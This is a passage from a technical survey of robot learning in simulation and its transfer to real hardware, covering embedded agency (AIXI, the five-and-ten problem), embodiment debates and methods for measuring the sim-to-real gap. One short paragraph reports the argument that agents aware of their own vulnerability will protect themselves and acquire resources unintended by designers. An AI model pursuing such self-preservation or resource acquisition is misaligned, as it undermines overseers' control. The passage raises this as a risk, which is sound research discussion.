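Walking suits compressed practice because a policy can learn it from a few body measurements, most of the contact is between feet and floor, and mistakes show up quickly. Seo and colleagues found that a discount factor of 0.97, which mainly counts rewards over the next 33 steps or so, worked well for walking. Dancing and other whole-body movements needed 0.99, or about 100 steps. *FastDSAC* (2026), which also trained policies in simulation for a real G1, used the same two values. FetchMan's policy, by contrast, received a single reward at the end of an attempt that lasted about 150 control steps.

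Simulating an arm can be as fast as simulating a walking robot. NVIDIA reports more than 150,000 steps per second for a simulated arm opening a cabinet and 135,000 for a walking humanoid. Providing enough variety is harder, because a grasping policy has to recognise different objects in different rooms and hold each one properly. Repeating the same grasp many times does not teach a robot to pick up an object with a different shape.

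On real robots, grasping also takes longer to learn than walking, but comparing hours overstates the difference. In *DayDreamer*, the A1 learned to walk in one hour, while the arm took eight hours to learn to move balls. The A1 acted 20 times a second and the arm only twice, so the A1 used about 72,000 control steps and the arm about 58,000. Simulation could therefore save more hours on the arm's task, if the simulated contact were accurate enough.

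Truong and colleagues' robots showed that a fast simulator can make up for simple physics in navigation, but precise assembly tolerates less simulation error. Su and colleagues argue that errors in simulated images and contact lead to misalignment on real robots, so they trained on the hardware. Their policy succeeded in 98.3 percent of the chemistry attempts, compared with 67.8 percent for the same model trained only on demonstrations, even though that version was given more demonstrations.

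## Agents outside their world and agents inside it

A simulator with perfect physics would still differ from the real world because the policy runs on a computer outside the simulation. When a simulated Go2 falls on its head, the fall cannot damage that computer, which also draws no power from the simulated battery and takes up no room in the simulated body. A real Go2 carries its computer inside it. A hard fall can break the computer, a flat battery stops it, and heat from the motors can slow it down, which delays the policy's actions. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that standard simulators also deliver the reward through a channel that the agent's actions cannot affect, whereas in the real world whatever produces the feedback is part of the agent's surroundings.

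A designer can imitate some of this, for example by ending the episode when the simulated battery is empty. But the policy would keep computing at zero charge if the episode continued.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence, is an agent of this kind in its purest form. It is a formula, and no computer can run it exactly. It treats the world as an unknown program q that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI considers every program that fits its experience so far and gives each one the weight

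w(q) = 2^(−ℓ(q))

where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one, so AIXI favours simple explanations. For each possible plan, it adds up the rewards that the programs would return, multiplied by their weights, and takes the first action of the best plan.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) argues that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and calls it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. But Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate. Nothing that happens in the world can overwrite AIXI's policy. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game.

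AIXI also cannot exist in any of the worlds it considers, because those worlds are computable and AIXI is not. If the real world contained a second AIXI, the first one's list would not include the true program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that guarantees that assume the true world is on the list would then not apply.

### What changes inside the world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use AIXI as a contrast to explain what is difficult about being part of the world. They imagine Alexei, who plays a video game, and Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Emmy faces four overlapping complications that Alexei does not.

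Alexei is outside the game, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into a score and look for the presses that score highest. Emmy is part of her world, with no clean boundary between the two. Her decision is itself a fact about that world, so there is no separate function to put it into. The world may also contain copies of her. If two identical robots run the same policy on the same observations, it is unclear whether each robot chooses for itself or for both.

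Emmy is also smaller than her world. Suppose her memory holds n bits and the rest of the world m bits. Her memory can be in 2ⁿ states and the whole world in 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ, so each state of her memory must represent 2ᵐ states of the world on average. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) adds that an exact model would have to include the agent, so her model of herself alone would be as big as she is. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those the evidence contradicts, but Emmy cannot store even one complete entry. A policy in a simulator may not have this problem, since a small grid world can be much simpler than the network that learns to cross it.

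Because she is part of the world, Emmy can study and improve herself. She then has to judge whether a changed version would still pursue her goals, even if it is more intelligent than she is. Finally, she is made of parts that can change or work against each other. A subroutine she sets up to earn money for a project might earn it in a way that ruins the project.

Demski and Garrabrant derive four research problems from these complications: how such an agent should choose, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can trust a successor, and how it can keep its parts working towards one goal. In their informal survey, they argue that existing theories of rational choice leave these problems out, but they do not measure how often the problems affect real machines.

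### How self-knowledge can spoil a choice

Their most precise example is the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a $5 or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof of what the agent would receive for each choice. If the program finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, the agent takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If there were a proof of P, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent did not take the $10, and in standard logic an if-statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also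 prove P. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5.

The agent still has this problem if it reasons with probabilities. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating what would happen if it did requires dividing zero by zero.

The argument shows that a sensible-looking rule can fail when an agent knows its own program. But none of the robots described so far chooses by searching for proofs. They learn by trying different actions, so they would soon discover that the $10 note is worth more. Demski and Garrabrant note a looser version of the problem that could affect learning agents. An agent that wrongly rates an action as bad will avoid it, and so may never get the feedback that would correct the mistake.

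Wyeth and Hutter tried to make AIXI part of its world by having it predict its own actions as well as its observations. They proved that this version can fail in a very simple world, where the reward repeats the agent's last action. However, the proof relies on a specially chosen sequence of actions, which the agent might never produce. Rescaling the agent's predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic world. Another variant, reflective AIXI, can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. It still assumes unlimited computation, so it doesn't describe an agent that has to fit inside a robot.

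### The big world hypothesis

The *big world hypothesis*, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton published in 2024, holds that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. In an earlier talk on the hypothesis, summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), Javed concluded that algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning are a promising approach.

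Suppose a robot can store only one estimate of floor friction, and it works in a building where half the rooms have a friction coefficient of 0.4 and the other half 0.8. A fixed estimate of 0.6 is wrong by 0.2 in every room. If the robot instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new measurement, then after it enters a different kind of room, 22 measurements bring the estimate within 0.04 of the correct value. The floors seem to change from the robot's perspective, even though they never do. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about big worlds in general. A robot with more memory could store a value for every room and stop learning.

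According to *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), developers typically train an agent, end its learning and then deploy it with a fixed policy. This often works. Hwangbo and colleagues' ANYmal, for example, kept walking on a fixed policy even after its body had changed. That result is consistent with the hypothesis, which predicts only that a robot that kept learning could do better in a large enough world. Continued learning also has drawbacks. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking whether a robot has kept its old skills as well as gained new ones, and tracking each version of its model.

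The hypothesis is hard to test in a simulator because simulated worlds are usually small. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) criticises existing tests for changing in unnatural ways and not capturing a small agent in a big world. One solution is to limit the agent. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* defines the goal as maximising average reward over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on computation.

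### Agents as part of the world's computation

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can be arbitrary and can prevent an agent from benefiting from a larger network. They derive the limit from the agent's place in the world instead. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which simple local rules determine each cell's next colour. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so a patch of cells could be an agent. Some cells would receive its inputs, some would store its memory and others would produce its actions, all under the same rules as the rest of the grid. Its capacity could never exceed the number of cells in its memory. They use the Game of Life only as an illustration and did not build an agent in it.

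To measure how well an agent keeps adapting, they define its *interactivity*:

I = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and actions, and K(future | past) is the length when the program can also use the agent's past. An agent that repeats one action forever scores about zero, because both terms are small. An agent that acts at random also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent scores high only if its behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past.

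No program can calculate K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues approximate interactivity with two predictors of the agent's behaviour, one frozen and one that keeps learning. The score is the frozen predictor's error minus the learning predictor's. They prove that an agent maximising this score is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, since the two errors are equal once learning stops. It shows that agents score higher on this measure by continuing to learn, but it doesn't show that a walking robot needs to keep learning.

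The experiment had no outside world. The agent observed only its own previous actions and had to keep producing new patterns that the predictor could learn. A policy with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component of neural networks, soon collapsed into actions without predictable structure. A deep linear network, which had no such units, kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave. Making this network deeper raised the score a lot, and making it wider raised it slightly. The predictor was linear in both cases, which may have favoured the linear policy. The experiment tested a network's ability to keep learning and did not test whether it would protect the computer it runs on.

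### When a decision changes the learner

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, came closer to that question by letting a network's decisions affect its own learning. The network classified images of handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 could lower its learning rate, and 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network accepted or rejected the current digit's effect by testing on recent images whether a copy of itself would do better with the changed rate. The researchers kept swapping the labels of random pairs of digits so that the network had to relearn them.

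Without swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating network. With a swap every 100 images, its accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. Man and colleagues found the same pattern with images of clothing, averaging over 20 runs.

The paper attributes the benefit to vulnerability, because a network that misreads a digit can harm itself. But in its published pseudocode, the learning rate changes according to the network's reading of the digit, so a misread digit never has an unexpected effect. The comparison networks had a constant or randomly changing rate. A network that adjusted its rate with the same test, but without the digits, might have done just as well. The experiment is good evidence that an adjustable learning rate helps when labels keep changing, but weak evidence that vulnerability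 helps.

Few experiments test whether training outside the world makes agents neglect their own hardware. A direct test would train three copies of a policy in the same simulator. Damage to the simulated robot's computer would slow the first copy down or erase part of it, but would not affect the second. The third would lose reward for the same damage but keep computing normally. If the third copy protected the computer as well as the first, an ordinary penalty would be enough to teach this behavior, as it can be for avoiding falls.

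Too much self-protection could also be a problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that agents which account for their own vulnerability and limited resources will protect themselves and acquire more resources, even if their designers did not intend it. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes penalizing agents for sensing and for using energy and computation, but it is a research plan with no results yet.

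### Brooks's case for bodies

Before warning in 1992 that programs from simulated robots would fail on real ones, Rodney Brooks argued more broadly in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that intelligence has to be grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he distinguished two parts of this idea. A *situated* robot responds to what is around it now instead of to an abstract description, and an *embodied* robot has a body through which it immediately senses the effects of its actions.

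Brooks was arguing against robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, which built a model of the room and planned inside it. These robots were extremely slow, even in rooms prepared for them, and their plans could fail to reflect what was happening in the actual room. Brooks proposed that robots look at the world often instead. He wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out.

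Rodney Brooks's group built robots with several simple layers of control, each linking sensors to motors. Allen, one of these robots, treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away, so it moved off when someone approached. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, avoided obstacles and followed moving objects. Each had four one-bit sensors and a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. The robots show that some useful behaviour needs no map, but they don't show that adding more layers of the same kind would produce conversation or mathematics.

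Brooks also took evolution as a sign that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can sense and move, since single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. But by his dates, almost 3 billion years passed before the first fish, so most of that time was not spent evolving animals with eyes and limbs. How long something took to evolve is also an uncertain measure of how difficult it is.

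*General Agents Need World Models* (2025) proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, one can reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to agents that act partly at random, and gives a reconstruction error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require. These results count against the idea that a general agent could rely on reflexes alone. They are compatible with Brooks's narrower point that a robot doesn't need a complete, explicit map, because the model may be implicit in how the agent behaves. The 2025 theorem also treats the agent as a policy separate from its environment, as AIXI does.

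### The reply from language models

Brooks recounts that in 1948 Alan Turing thought learning languages would depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible for a machine, and recommended games and codebreaking instead. An undated essay on the robotics website Robohub similarly says that ordinary conversation is hard to program because people bring knowledge of physical space to it.

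Language models have since learned to converse from text, without limbs and at first without images. They have also greatly changed programming and mathematics. A machine does not need its own body to use language or reason well, so the strong form of the claim is wrong.

A weaker form of the argument for embodiment is harder to dismiss, because people with bodies wrote the training text, and a model may have learned from their experience of the physical world without having any of its own. Nobody can remove that experience from the text to see what would be left. The models' remaining weaknesses also fit Brooks's emphasis on a world that keeps moving. Even the best model did much worse than people at the games in Realtime-Bench. But Schneider and colleagues reduced a similar weakness by training a model in games that keep moving, without giving it a body. Being situated in time may therefore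 matter more for such tasks than having a body.

Brooks now applies his argument mainly to hands. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) repeats his ten-year forecast from the previous spring that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Su and colleagues' chemistry robots show that learned manipulation can already be precise. But they learned on real hardware, so their success is also consistent with Brooks's view that such skills have to come from contact with the world.

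## General methods for closing the gap, and how well simulation predicts reality

Su and colleagues avoided simulation errors by training on hardware, but many robots still learn at least partly in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues divide the remedies into those that make the simulator more like the real robot and those that make the policy tolerate the remaining differences. Developers usually combine the two, measuring what they can and varying the rest in simulation.

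### Domain randomisation

A simulator has many settings whose true values nobody knows exactly, such as friction, mass, motor strength and latency. Let e stand for one complete set of values. *Domain randomisation* draws a new e for each episode and searches for the policy π with the highest average return:

J_avg(π) = E_e[ J(π, e) ]

Here J(π, e) is the expected return in a simulator with settings e, and E_e is the average over the range the designer chose. If the policy works across that range and the real robot's settings fall within it, the designer doesn't need to find their exact values. The same method works for images if the simulator varies textures and lighting. But the objective is an average, so a policy can score well and still fail under a rare combination of settings.

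A range that is too narrow may not include the real robot's values, while one that is too wide makes the policy cautious. The car in the section on delay needed 25 metres to brake from 20 metres per second. If its latency in training varies from 0 to 200 milliseconds, a policy that must never cross the stop line has to command full braking 29 metres before it. If the real latency is 100 milliseconds, 27 metres would be enough. The extra two metres hardly matter in traffic, but a racing car that brakes early at every bend loses time. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026) warn of this problem in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*.

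OpenAI's robot hand, which learned in simulation to turn a cube and later to solve a Rubik's Cube, is the best-known early success. For the later version, OpenAI used a program that widened the range of simulated physics step by step as the policy became successful, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. Other researchers have used recordings from the real robot to choose the ranges.

Sources differ on whether randomisation helps with timing. Aljalbout and colleagues list system delays among the things a designer can vary and say randomisation reduces every kind of gap. Maghsoumi and Fallah say it covers physics and sensing but not the timing of computation. Both can be right, because randomisation covers a delay only if the simulator includes one. The randomised range must also contain the true delay, including its occasional long spikes, and the policy needs a memory of its pending commands.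 OpenAI's robot hand, for example, used a policy with memory.

Varying a simulator's parameters cannot reproduce effects that the simulator leaves out. In the lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, Shi calls these omissions non-parametric mismatches, and calls wrong values, such as an incorrect mass, parametric mismatches. For example, if the simulated ground is rigid, the robot's feet will never sink into it, whatever the friction value. If a policy trained this way copes with ground covered in thick bark, it does so by luck.

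### System identification

Developers can also measure the robot. In *system identification*, they record its movements, replay the same commands in the simulator and adjust the settings until the two match:

ê = the e that minimises (1/T) · Σ_t ‖ s_sim(t, e) − s_real(t) ‖

T is the number of recorded steps, and s_sim and s_real are the simulated and real states at step t. Van der Heijden and colleagues found their drone's hidden delays in a similar way.

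The recordings have to contain enough information to determine the unknown values. A recording of a robot standing still reveals little about friction. If a motor pushes a sliding block, doubling both the motor's force and the block's mass leaves the acceleration unchanged, so no recording of that push can separate the two. Shi describes a method that addresses this by having the robot make the movements that reveal the most about the unknown values.

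Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, held a 36-kilogram robot boat that collects floating rubbish in place and measured its thrust at a series of fixed commands. A microcontroller limited how fast the commands could change, so going from full reverse to full forward took up to two seconds. They included both the measured thrust and this limit in the simulator.

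To find where performance was lost, they ran matched tests in simulation and on the water under 14 kinds of disturbance. In both, a program calculated what the camera would report about a target, so differences in image recognition could not affect the comparison. The boat reached its targets to within centimetres, but the thruster model was still the main source of lost performance. Part of the reason may be that a test on a stationary boat cannot show how thrust changes once water flows past the propellers.

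A measured value can also go out of date. The boat gets heavier as its net fills, and a walking robot's motors weaken as they heat up. Designers therefore often measure a value and then randomise around it. When the simulator lacks an effect, they can train a neural network on the remaining errors and add its corrections to the simulation. Hwangbo and colleagues' learned motor model is a related solution for a single component.

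### A teacher that knows more than its student

A simulator can give a policy information that no real robot has, such as the exact friction under each foot. Tan and colleagues found that extra readings can make transfer worse. *Teacher-student training* uses the extra information during training only, in three steps:

1. A teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning in simulation, with the settings e as an extra input.
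2. A student policy, which receives only what the real robot's sensors can provide, learns to imitate the teacher's actions.
3. The student runs on the robot.

The teacher learns quickly because it doesn't have to infer what it is standing on. The student then copies good actions, which is easier than discovering them. In a variant that Shi describes, only the network that estimates values during training receives the extra information. The robot doesn't need that network after training, so a single round of training is enough.

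The method fails when the teacher acts on information the student cannot infer, as FetchMan's scripted program did when it switched from walking to reaching.

### Adapting from recent history

The student can often work out the missing information from what has just happened. If a leg receives a command to push and moves less than expected, the ground may be soft or the motor weak. *Rapid Motor Adaptation* builds on this. In simulation, one network compresses the settings into a short list of numbers, z = μ(e), and the policy learns to act on z together with its ordinary observation. A second network, φ, then learns to estimate z from recent observations and actions:

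ẑ = φ(recent observations, recent actions)

Training makes ẑ as close to z as possible. On the real robot, e is unknown, so the policy uses ẑ, which φ keeps updating. Causes that call for the same response can share a z, so the robot doesn't need to distinguish soft ground from a weak motor.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proved that a policy without such an estimate can have a loss that no amount of training removes. Suppose a long step is better than a short one by δ on a dry floor and worse by δ on a wet floor, and the two floors look identical. A policy that takes the long step with probability p loses (1 − p) · δ on the dry floor and p · δ on the wet one. At least one of these losses is δ/2 or more, whatever p is. More simulated practice doesn't help, because the policy still can't tell which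 floor it is on.

But adaptation takes time. A robot can't detect a wet floor until it steps on it, and it may fall on that first step. Han and Feng therefore make their policy cautious at first and let it take more risk as its estimate improves. The network φ was also trained only on the differences that the designer varied in simulation, so its estimates may be wrong when other things differ.

### Training on simulated and real data together

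Real recordings are scarce, but they contain the effects that the simulator lacks. *Joint training*, or co-training, mixes a small number of real demonstrations with a large number of simulated ones. The simulated data supply variety, and the real data show how actual cameras, motors and objects behave.

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SimFoundry* with simulated scenes rebuilt from video. Joint training raised π₀.₅'s real-world success rate at putting away a marker from 60 to 92 percent. Some tasks needed no real demonstrations. A two-armed robot trained only in simulation put a pot on a stove in 99 percent of attempts.

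Results were weaker when one policy had to learn many tasks. Training in simulation on 13 tasks raised the average real-world success rate on those tasks from 28 to 46 percent. Little of this improvement carried over to seven other tasks, where the success rate stayed at 26 percent. A version that started from a different pretrained model reached 29 percent on those seven.

The table summarises which mismatches each method can cover.

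| Method | Can cover | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Any property the simulator has a setting for, including delay | Missing effects and values outside the range |
| System identification | Properties that affect the recorded movements | Changes after the measurement |
| Teacher and student | Hidden properties that the robot's sensors can reveal indirectly | Anything the sensors cannot reveal |
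| Adaptation from history | Changes that show up in the robot's recent movements | Hazards the robot has not yet touched |
| Joint training | Any effect in the real recordings, including unfamiliar kinds of contact | Situations nobody recorded |

Joint training also has a timing gap. Demonstrations that people record by steering the robot include human reaction times but not the time the policy will need to compute its actions.

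### More realism or less?

Truong and colleagues' navigation policies transferred better when trained without leg physics, but Hwangbo and colleagues' robot fell immediately unless its walking policy was trained with accurate simulated motors. The results differ because Truong and colleagues' policies left the legs to Spot's own controller, while Hwangbo and colleagues' policies set the joint targets directly. The boat's policy also commanded the thrusters directly, which fits the finding that errors in the thruster model did the most harm.

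How much physical detail a simulator needs depends mainly on whether a controller on the robot handles the physics so that the learned policy doesn't have to. With such a controller, detailed physics mostly slows training down. Otherwise, the simulator has to reproduce the physics that will affect the policy on the real robot.

A controller rarely hides all the details of a robot's motion. Qian and colleagues' Go2 also had a controller that managed its legs, but it still failed most of its attempts after training with idealised motion. The controller hid the forces on the feet but not its own slow response to commands, which mattered in a narrow passage. In such a case, the simulator can leave out the legs but must model how the walking robot follows commands. Qian and colleagues' fitted model did this with little overhead.

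Cameras are another exception, because a motor controller cannot compensate for an unrealistic image. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend choosing inputs that are easier to simulate, such as depth images instead of colour images. They also cite research in which a model that was accurate mainly where rewards were high led to better control than a uniformly accurate one, which is a further reason to add realism selectively.

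Software can also hide a delay from the policy. The boat took about 250 milliseconds to process each image. Its program recorded when the camera took the image, then used the boat's current position to recalculate where the target was relative to the boat. This gave the policy an up-to-date position without any special training, but it works only if the target is stationary.

### Ways to measure the gap

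The simplest measure of a simulator is the *replay error*, the same average distance that system identification minimises. Developers can compute it from existing recordings. But a low error on the recordings used for fitting is weak evidence of accuracy, so they should also test on recordings kept out of the fitting. Replay suits arms better than walking robots, because nothing corrects the simulated robot during a replay, and a tiny error in balance can grow into a fall even in a good simulator.

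For policies that use cameras, researchers also compare simulated and real images, either pixel by pixel or by the features a neural network extracts. These measures describe the simulator, and a policy may be sensitive to differences they miss. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore list separate measures of how well a policy transfers, such as success rate, total reward and task-specific quantities like path length. A success rate is easy to understand, but one of two policies with the same rate may fail harmlessly and the other dangerously.

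Developers often just want to know which of several policies to put on the robot. Kadian and colleagues' correlation coefficient was an early measure for this. The simulated and real scores don't have to match, since a simulator that adds ten points to every score still gets a perfect correlation of 1. But the correlation can be high even when the wrong policy scores best in simulation. If three policies succeed in 80, 70 and 40 percent of real attempts, and in 60, 65 and 30 percent of simulated ones, the correlation is 0.93, but choosing by simulated score would put the second-best policy on the robot.

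The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how costly such mistakes are:

MMRV = (1/N) · Σ_i max_j V(i, j)

N is the number of policies. V(i, j) is the difference between the real success rates of policies i and j if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. An MMRV of zero would mean a perfect ranking. In the example, the first two policies each have a worst violation of 0.10 and the third has none, so the MMRV is about 0.067.

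### Three simulators against a real arm

SIMPLER, a 2024 simulator, was built to predict how policies trained on real data would perform on real robot arms. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared it with two later simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. The researchers tested five vision-language-action models on up to nine tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real attempts. They changed the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects, and compared the models' simulated and real rankings for each kind of change. SIMPLER had no tests with new objects.

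| Simulator | Correlation of rankings | Correlation of scores | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |

REALM was the best overall, but results varied widely with the kind of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the models matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the images changed. REALM and VLA-Arena were equally good at identifying the best model, since both put π₀.₅ first for every kind of change, which was right in three cases out of four.

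The real-world rankings are themselves uncertain. With five attempts per task, each real-world score is based on about 45 attempts, with a typical error of around 7 percentage points. Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking changes the rank correlation by 0.1, so small differences in correlation between simulators mean little.

The study also found that new objects reduced the real arm's performance most, followed by new layouts. REALM showed the same pattern, but in VLA-Arena, new layouts reduced performance much more than new objects did. A developer relying on VLA-Arena might therefore have worked on the wrong weakness.

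Giving the models a little practice in the simulator before testing them made REALM more accurate, raising the correlation between its rankings and real-world rankings from 0.70 to 0.875. Practice gets a model used to the simulator's images, so its score depends more on its skill. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, REALM was worse at predicting how much each kind of change would hurt real-world performance than it was with no practice, probably because the models had begun to memorise the tasks.

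### Simulations rebuilt from real scenes

Building a simulated copy of a particular kitchen or workbench by hand takes a long time. Ranawaka and colleagues automated this with SimFoundry, which builds the scene from a single video. The program separates the objects in the image, generates a 3D shape for each and estimates its position. It then places everything in a physics simulator and removes overlaps, taking about five minutes per object. It can also produce variations of the scene with different objects, layouts or tasks.

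Across seven tasks, simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.911, with an MMRV of 0.018. Four of the tasks had results for five models, and the other three had results for only three models. With only three models, a correlation above 0.9 would occur about one time in seven even if simulated and real scores were unrelated. The agreement across seven tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, but the average correlation is a rough estimate.

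An earlier system, PolaRiS, scored more than 0.59 lower on the same measure. The models in that comparison had no training in either simulator, but PolaRiS predicts better when they have some.

A simulator can rank models correctly and still give inaccurate success rates. In one example from NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* project page, a model succeeded in 28 percent of simulated attempts and 16 percent of real ones. Its physics is also partly guesswork, because SimFoundry uses a vision-language model to estimate each object's mass and friction from its appearance, and a full milk carton looks the same as an empty one.

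Rebuilt scenes can also help a developer decide when to stop training. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a policy for packing a soft toy did best after 5,000 training iterations and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot, so the last version would have been a poor choice. Each score on the robot came from only 16 to 27 attempts.

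World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes the broadest claims. The company presented policies for routing cables, moving test tubes and picking single pencils from a pile. It reports that the policies were trained without real data and that several ran for an hour on real robots without human help. However, the simulations were built using real data, including recorded demonstrations of the tasks.

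World Labs tested several versions of a policy on one task, passing a cube from one robot hand to the other. Each version made 2,000 simulated attempts and 100 real ones, 50 with familiar cube positions and 50 with new ones. World Labs reports that the versions ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality, with similar regions of success and failure. With 50 real attempts for each type of position, two versions must differ by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the test cannot confirm smaller differences.

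World Labs is promoting its own product, and an uninterrupted hour doesn't show how often other runs failed. The company also presents the combination of direct transfer and reliable prediction as a first, although Ranawaka and colleagues had reported both a month earlier, on two kinds of robot.

### Learned world models as test beds

A learned world model can replace the physics simulator. It predicts the next camera image from past images and the robot's action, and the policy responds to the predicted image as if it came from a camera. The model learns from recordings how objects move, so nobody has to specify friction or build 3D shapes.

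*WorldEval* (2025) used such a model to rank policies and successive versions of the same policy, and reported a strong correlation with real results and better predictions than rebuilt simulations. The video-generation company Runway and the robot maker 1X report similar results with their own models. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies in Runway's model and describes the results as early. 1X uses its model to decide which version of a policy to keep.

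The model's training data limit what it can predict. A model trained mostly on successful demonstrations may show a cup rising with the gripper even when the fingers have missed the handle, which would make a clumsy policy look better than it is. Recordings of robots acting on their own contain more such failures, and 1X reports the effect of adding more of them to the training data.

Like a turn-based simulator, a test bed that waits while the policy computes overstates how well large, slow policies perform in the real world, even if its images are realistic.

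### When the better controller is the worse one

Maghsoumi and Fallah call the resulting error a *performance flip*, in which the controller that ranks highest in simulation does worse than its rivals on the real track. They attribute it to controllers that exploit flaws in the simulation, such as unrealistically smooth motion or perfect sensing. Their paper proposes ways to test for flips but contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how common they are. Van der Heijden and colleagues measured a flip with their drone, where the policy trained without delay looked better in simulation but flew worse in reality.

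Racing makes flips more likely because a fast lap leaves little room for error. A car at 10 metres per second travels 20 centimetres during a typical 20-millisecond delay and 1.5 metres during a single 150-millisecond spike. The spike hardly changes the average delay but can make the car hit a wall. Maghsoumi and Fallah therefore recommend reporting the longest 1 or 5 percent of delays instead of the average.

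They also recommend adding delay and sensor noise to the simulation in small steps and plotting how each controller's performance falls. A controller may drive well at one delay and lose control at a slightly longer one. If two controllers swap ranks within the range of delays measured on the real car, their ranking in a simulator without delay does not predict which will win on the track.
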